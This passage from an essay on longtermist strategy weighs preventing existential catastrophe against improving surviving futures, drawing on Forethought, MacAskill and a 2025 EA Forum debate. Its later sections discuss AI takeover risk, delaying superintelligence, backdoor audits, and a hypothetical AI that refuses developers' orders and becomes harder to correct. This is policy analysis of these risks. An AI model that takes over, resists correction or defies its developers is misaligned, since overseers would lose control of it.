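That figure assumes that people can measure existential impact exactly, which they cannot. It also depends on how widely existential and trajectory impacts vary. If trajectory impacts varied three times as widely, the figure would fall to about 74 per cent. So the rule of thumb works well if good futures are fairly similar or if nobody can tell which actions would improve them.

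### What rivals can agree on

A rule can also be useful because other people will accept it. One reply to MacAskill and Assadi is that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. Giving up Maxipok might encourage people to attempt "pivotal acts", in which one party settles the outcome for everyone.

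Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave a reason to worry about this in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). His view was roughly that attempts to change civilisation's long-run course are just long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this cynical and oversimplified. Rivals with other values would then have every reason to resist those attempts.

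The coordination argument is strongest for extinction and AI takeover, which almost no government wants, and weaker for catastrophes that would benefit some parties. A country's rulers might see a permanent world order under their control as a triumph, while everyone else might see it as an existential catastrophe. Rivals who all promised to prevent existential catastrophe could therefore mean different things by it, and the outcomes they could most easily agree to prevent would be a narrower set than Bostrom's category.

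Some ways of improving the future don't require a shared ideal either. Forethought suggests that major treaties, particularly on digital rights and space, should need explicit renewal, and that states should temporarily ban anyone from acquiring resources beyond the Earth. Countries could accept both proposals without agreeing on what to do with the galaxies. But a country that expects to be far ahead in ten years would have less reason to sign.

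### Aiming for a society that can choose well

Cotton-Barratt's alternative keeps Maxipok and adds another aim. In *Beyond Maxipok*, he argues that a civilisation has to get a great many decisions right to come close to the best it could do, and is vanishingly unlikely to do so by luck. A great future would therefore almost certainly come from some process that reliably makes good decisions, which he calls good reflective governance. Like extinction, it might last, since a society that decides well would try to leave the future to successors who decide at least as well.

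He compares the future to a landscape in fog. People can usually plan for specific events less than about 20 years ahead. Beyond a thousand years, and perhaps much sooner, they can hardly predict the effects of their actions, unless those actions lead to a state that almost never ends. He therefore recommends that people try to avoid existential catastrophe and make civilisation more likely to reach good reflective governance before the fog becomes too thick.

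Cotton-Barratt warns against rushing into this, because nobody yet knows what good reflective governance requires. A dictator who reflected carefully but missed something valuable might also stay in power for ever. He worries more about leaving something out at the start than about including too much, since a good process could later discard what it didn't need. For now, he favours encouraging honesty, cooperation and the search for truth throughout society. A follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, gives higher priority to AI systems that help people become wiser and work together.

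The argument assumes that good processes tend to reach similar conclusions, which is one of the points in dispute. Cotton-Barratt says it needs only the weaker assumption that people today have no reason to prefer one adequate process to another. Good reflective governance also does not have to be human, since an AI civilisation might be able to correct its mistakes too.

MacAskill has a similar aim, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to high ground, where lost travellers should head even if they don't yet know their destination. Past generations have repeatedly designed ideal societies that their descendants found appalling, so he thinks people should not try to design another. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because it gives no way to choose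 between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that people can become wiser.

MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might need adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that some goods are worth having whatever else a person wants. For a society, these could include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. MacAskill adds keeping options open, helping people reflect on their values, letting better arguments win, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

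MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some of its items conflict. The more firmly a society protects its arrangements, the fewer options it leaves to later generations. Abundance and safety are both on the list, so viatopia doesn't by itself settle whether to speed up AI, the question he uses to argue against the piecemeal approach.

MacAskill and Assadi also propose a broader category than existential catastrophe. They call an event a grand challenge if the decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. A decision would qualify if it changed the chance of survival by 0.08 percentage points, or the share of possible value achieved by 0.01 percentage points. AI takeover would easily meet this standard, and so might the rights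 of digital beings or the rules for settling space.

A low threshold makes it harder to overlook a lasting change just because it falls short of catastrophe, but it also includes many problems without ranking them. Bostrom complains that Beckstead's broader principle gives too little guidance. The same complaint applies here, though less strongly, because most everyday decisions would not meet the threshold.

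### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much difference extra work would make). Forethought guesses that surviving but falling far short of the best possible future is about 100 times as large a problem as catastrophe this century and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable.

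Taken literally, these figures imply that work on better futures is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable. Forethought concludes, much more cautiously, that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in value. This caution is sensible because all three figures are rough guesses. At the low end of Forethought's estimates, the difference in scale is less than twofold, and either kind of work could be more valuable.

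The estimate of neglectedness depends partly on how much people will eventually do to prevent extinction. The US government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent risk of everyone in the country dying. Forethought doesn't expect them to spend that much, but it expects spending to rise as the dangers become obvious, and it sees no comparable demand for making good use of distant stars.

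Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett questioned this calculation in Tremlett's symposium. Departments use the figure to choose between ordinary safety measures, and Clay pointed out that spending per life is far higher on air transport than on preventing disease. Americans also ranked extinction risk sixth among eight tasks in a survey by Coleman and colleagues, which suggests that demand for preventing extinction may be weaker than Forethought thinks. If so, work to prevent extinction will stay more neglected, and work on better futures will have less of an advantage.

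The strongest reply to Forethought is that AI takeover is closer and easier to do something about, and Forethought itself gives several reasons to think so. A company can pay for alignment research, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, without anyone else's agreement. Rights for AI systems and rules for space need laws, often international ones, which people may oppose out of self-interest. Some of these questions will also become pressing only after AI systems can do much of the research themselves, so early work on them might turn out to be irrelevant.

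Superintelligence could also arrive before work on better futures has had time to develop as a field. AI safety took many years to do so. Forethought said in August 2025 that the most neglected areas look comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

However, work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when almost nobody could get a job or fund a project in it, and dozens of organisations now work on it. Forethought proposes starting, as AI safety did, with small versions of the later problems. Deciding what values to give current AI systems is practice for deciding what values to give a superintelligence, and rules for mining asteroids could set precedents for dividing up the stars. The history of AI safety is some evidence that this approach could work, but people tend to remember the fields that grew and forget the ones that didn't.

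Forethought also argues that problems that seem at all tractable rarely differ enormously in tractability. If each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. One a hundred times less tractable would need a hundred doublings, more than anyone could ever supply. So if preventing catastrophe is a typical problem, the pessimistic end of Forethought's own range comes close to implying that better futures are out of reach.

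Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who now works for Forethought, is more optimistic. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) supposes that humanity has a 10 per cent risk of extinction and, if it survives, a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future, with all other futures worth 1 per cent as much. Removing the risk of extinction would then add as much expected value as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points (the post says 1.9 per cent). Bentham's Bulldog thinks a concerted research effort might raise that chance by a few points, while only around ten people work specifically on doing so. But the post gives no evidence for the estimate of a few points, on which the comparison depends.

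### The debate of March 2025

In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held from 17 to 23 March, members of the online community debated this choice. They considered whether the next person or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that reducing extinction risk should come first, and could add their reasons.

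The people who gave reasons in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) took positions across most of the scale from agreement to disagreement. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly, Kenneth Diao stopped one step short of the strongest disagreement, and David Mathers wrote that he had no idea. Several people thought that improving good futures might matter more but doubted that anyone could do it. Tremlett added that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, whereas most moral outlooks favour preventing extinction. Derek Shiller replied, in effect, that preventing extinction therefore needs less help, because everyone has reason to worry about it but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Others feared that the future would contain so much suffering that survival might be bad on balance.

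Much of the argument was about the word "our". The organisers defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would not have caused extinction. Most work on AI safety therefore counted as improving the future. Kiely ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI systems without moral value as extinction, but Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about morality would then also disagree about what counted as extinction.

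The definition also explains part of the gap between forecasts. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent, because he could hardly imagine a catastrophe that left no AI systems running. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, put the chance at about 90 per cent without a moratorium. He expected AI to destroy the biosphere and didn't think the AI systems left behind would matter morally.

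MacAskill proposed separating four aims: ensuring that intelligent life has a future at all, making human-run futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-run futures better. This clarifies the question about disempowerment, since someone can care a great deal about keeping humans in control without thinking extinction is likely.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

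jackva, another member of the forum, doubted that the debate was worth having in public. Few projects clearly belong on only one side, and discussing trade-offs against extinction could put off people who would otherwise help to prevent catastrophes. One post from the week likewise argued that activities serving both purposes have more leverage than those that only improve the future. That is a good reason not to divide every project into one kind or the other, but it doesn't help when an action advances one aim at the expense of the other.

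### Delaying superintelligence

A delay could serve both aims by giving researchers time to make AI safe and everyone else time to think. How long a delay is worth having depends on how quickly its benefits level off. MacAskill thinks the value of slowing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, rises no faster than the logarithm of the explosion's length. If so, extending it from six months to a year is worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to 20, and is much easier to achieve. On a logarithmic curve, the first extra six months would provide almost a fifth of the gain from extending the explosion from six months to 20 years.

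MacAskill favours pausing when AI reaches about human level. He is less sure about slowing down now, and leans slightly towards thinking faster progress today would be good. He expects that if the intelligence explosion came earlier, a shortage of computing power would slow it and society would recognise the danger sooner.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an immediate worldwide halt instead. If making superintelligence safe takes decades whatever anyone does, a short pause achieves almost nothing. MacAskill answers that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that a short pause would be enough in some possible cases.

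How much to concentrate on preventing AI takeover depends heavily on how likely takeover is. MacAskill imagines someone who puts the risk at 90 per cent and expects other failures to destroy half the value of futures without takeover. The table extends his example to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent. Both people count a future after AI takeover as worthless.

| What people achieve | Expected value if takeover risk is 90% | Expected value if takeover risk is 10% |
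|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 45% |
| Halving the risk of takeover | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Halving the loss from other failures | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Halving both | 41% | 71% |

MacAskill uses the case where takeover risk is 90 per cent to argue for a mixed strategy. Eliminating that risk is probably harder than halving both problems, and would raise the value to 50 per cent, only slightly more than halving both would. But the table also shows that when takeover risk is this high, work on other failures is worth little unless someone reduces takeover risk too.

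The two views lead to different decisions once AI is safe enough. Suppose engineers have found a reliable way to align superintelligence, but one company would control it and nobody has decided how to treat digital minds. A rule that puts preventing disempowerment first gives no further reason to wait. Someone aiming for good reflective governance might want to wait several more years, even if that slightly raised the risk that a less careful developer would launch a dangerous system in the meantime.

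### When a few people could seize power

Preventing disempowerment by AI does not include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, because humans would still be in charge. Whether Maxipok covers such a takeover depends on how bad the group's rule would be. On a single scale, preventing it matters in proportion to how much long-run value the takeover would lose. Forethought notes that many people work against autocracy but very few work on preventing AI-enabled military coups, though it considers this plausibly the most effective way to reduce the risk.

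Some precautions help against both AI takeover and coups. MacAskill suggests auditing AI models for backdoors and getting agreement that AI systems should follow the law. But an AI that refuses unlawful orders is less obedient to its developers, and if that made it harder to correct, it could raise the risk of AI takeover while lowering the risk of a coup. In that case, someone who cared only about AI takeover would choose the more obedient system, while someone who feared both would have to compare the two risks.

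The same conflict arises over who should build superintelligence. A single project could avoid a race and take more care, but MacAskill warns that intense centralisation would make a human takeover more likely. The table compares the two approaches using invented figures.

| Outcome | Value | Probability with competing developers | Probability with a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control and able to correct mistakes | 0.4 | 70% | 55% |
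| Permanent rule by a small group | 0.1 | 10% | 35% |
| AI takeover | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Expected value | | 0.29 | 0.255 |

Competing developers offer the higher expected value, but the single project halves the risk of AI takeover. Maxipok could favour either, depending on how much value an outcome must destroy to count as a catastrophe. Permanent rule by a small group would lose about two-thirds of the value expected with competing developers. If the threshold is 90 per cent, such rule isn't a catastrophe, and Maxipok favours the single project, much as it favoured Forethought's Strong World Government. Maxipok favours competition if the threshold is half, because such rule is then a catastrophe too. The case for competition is stronger if Davidson is right that rule by a human dictator could be worse than rule by AI.

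Another option is for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argues that this would be safer than any single actor building it. Several governments could watch each other, which would make it harder for one leader to seize control. But the coalition would leave out China, and would have to persuade China that the coalition's success was not the catastrophe it feared.
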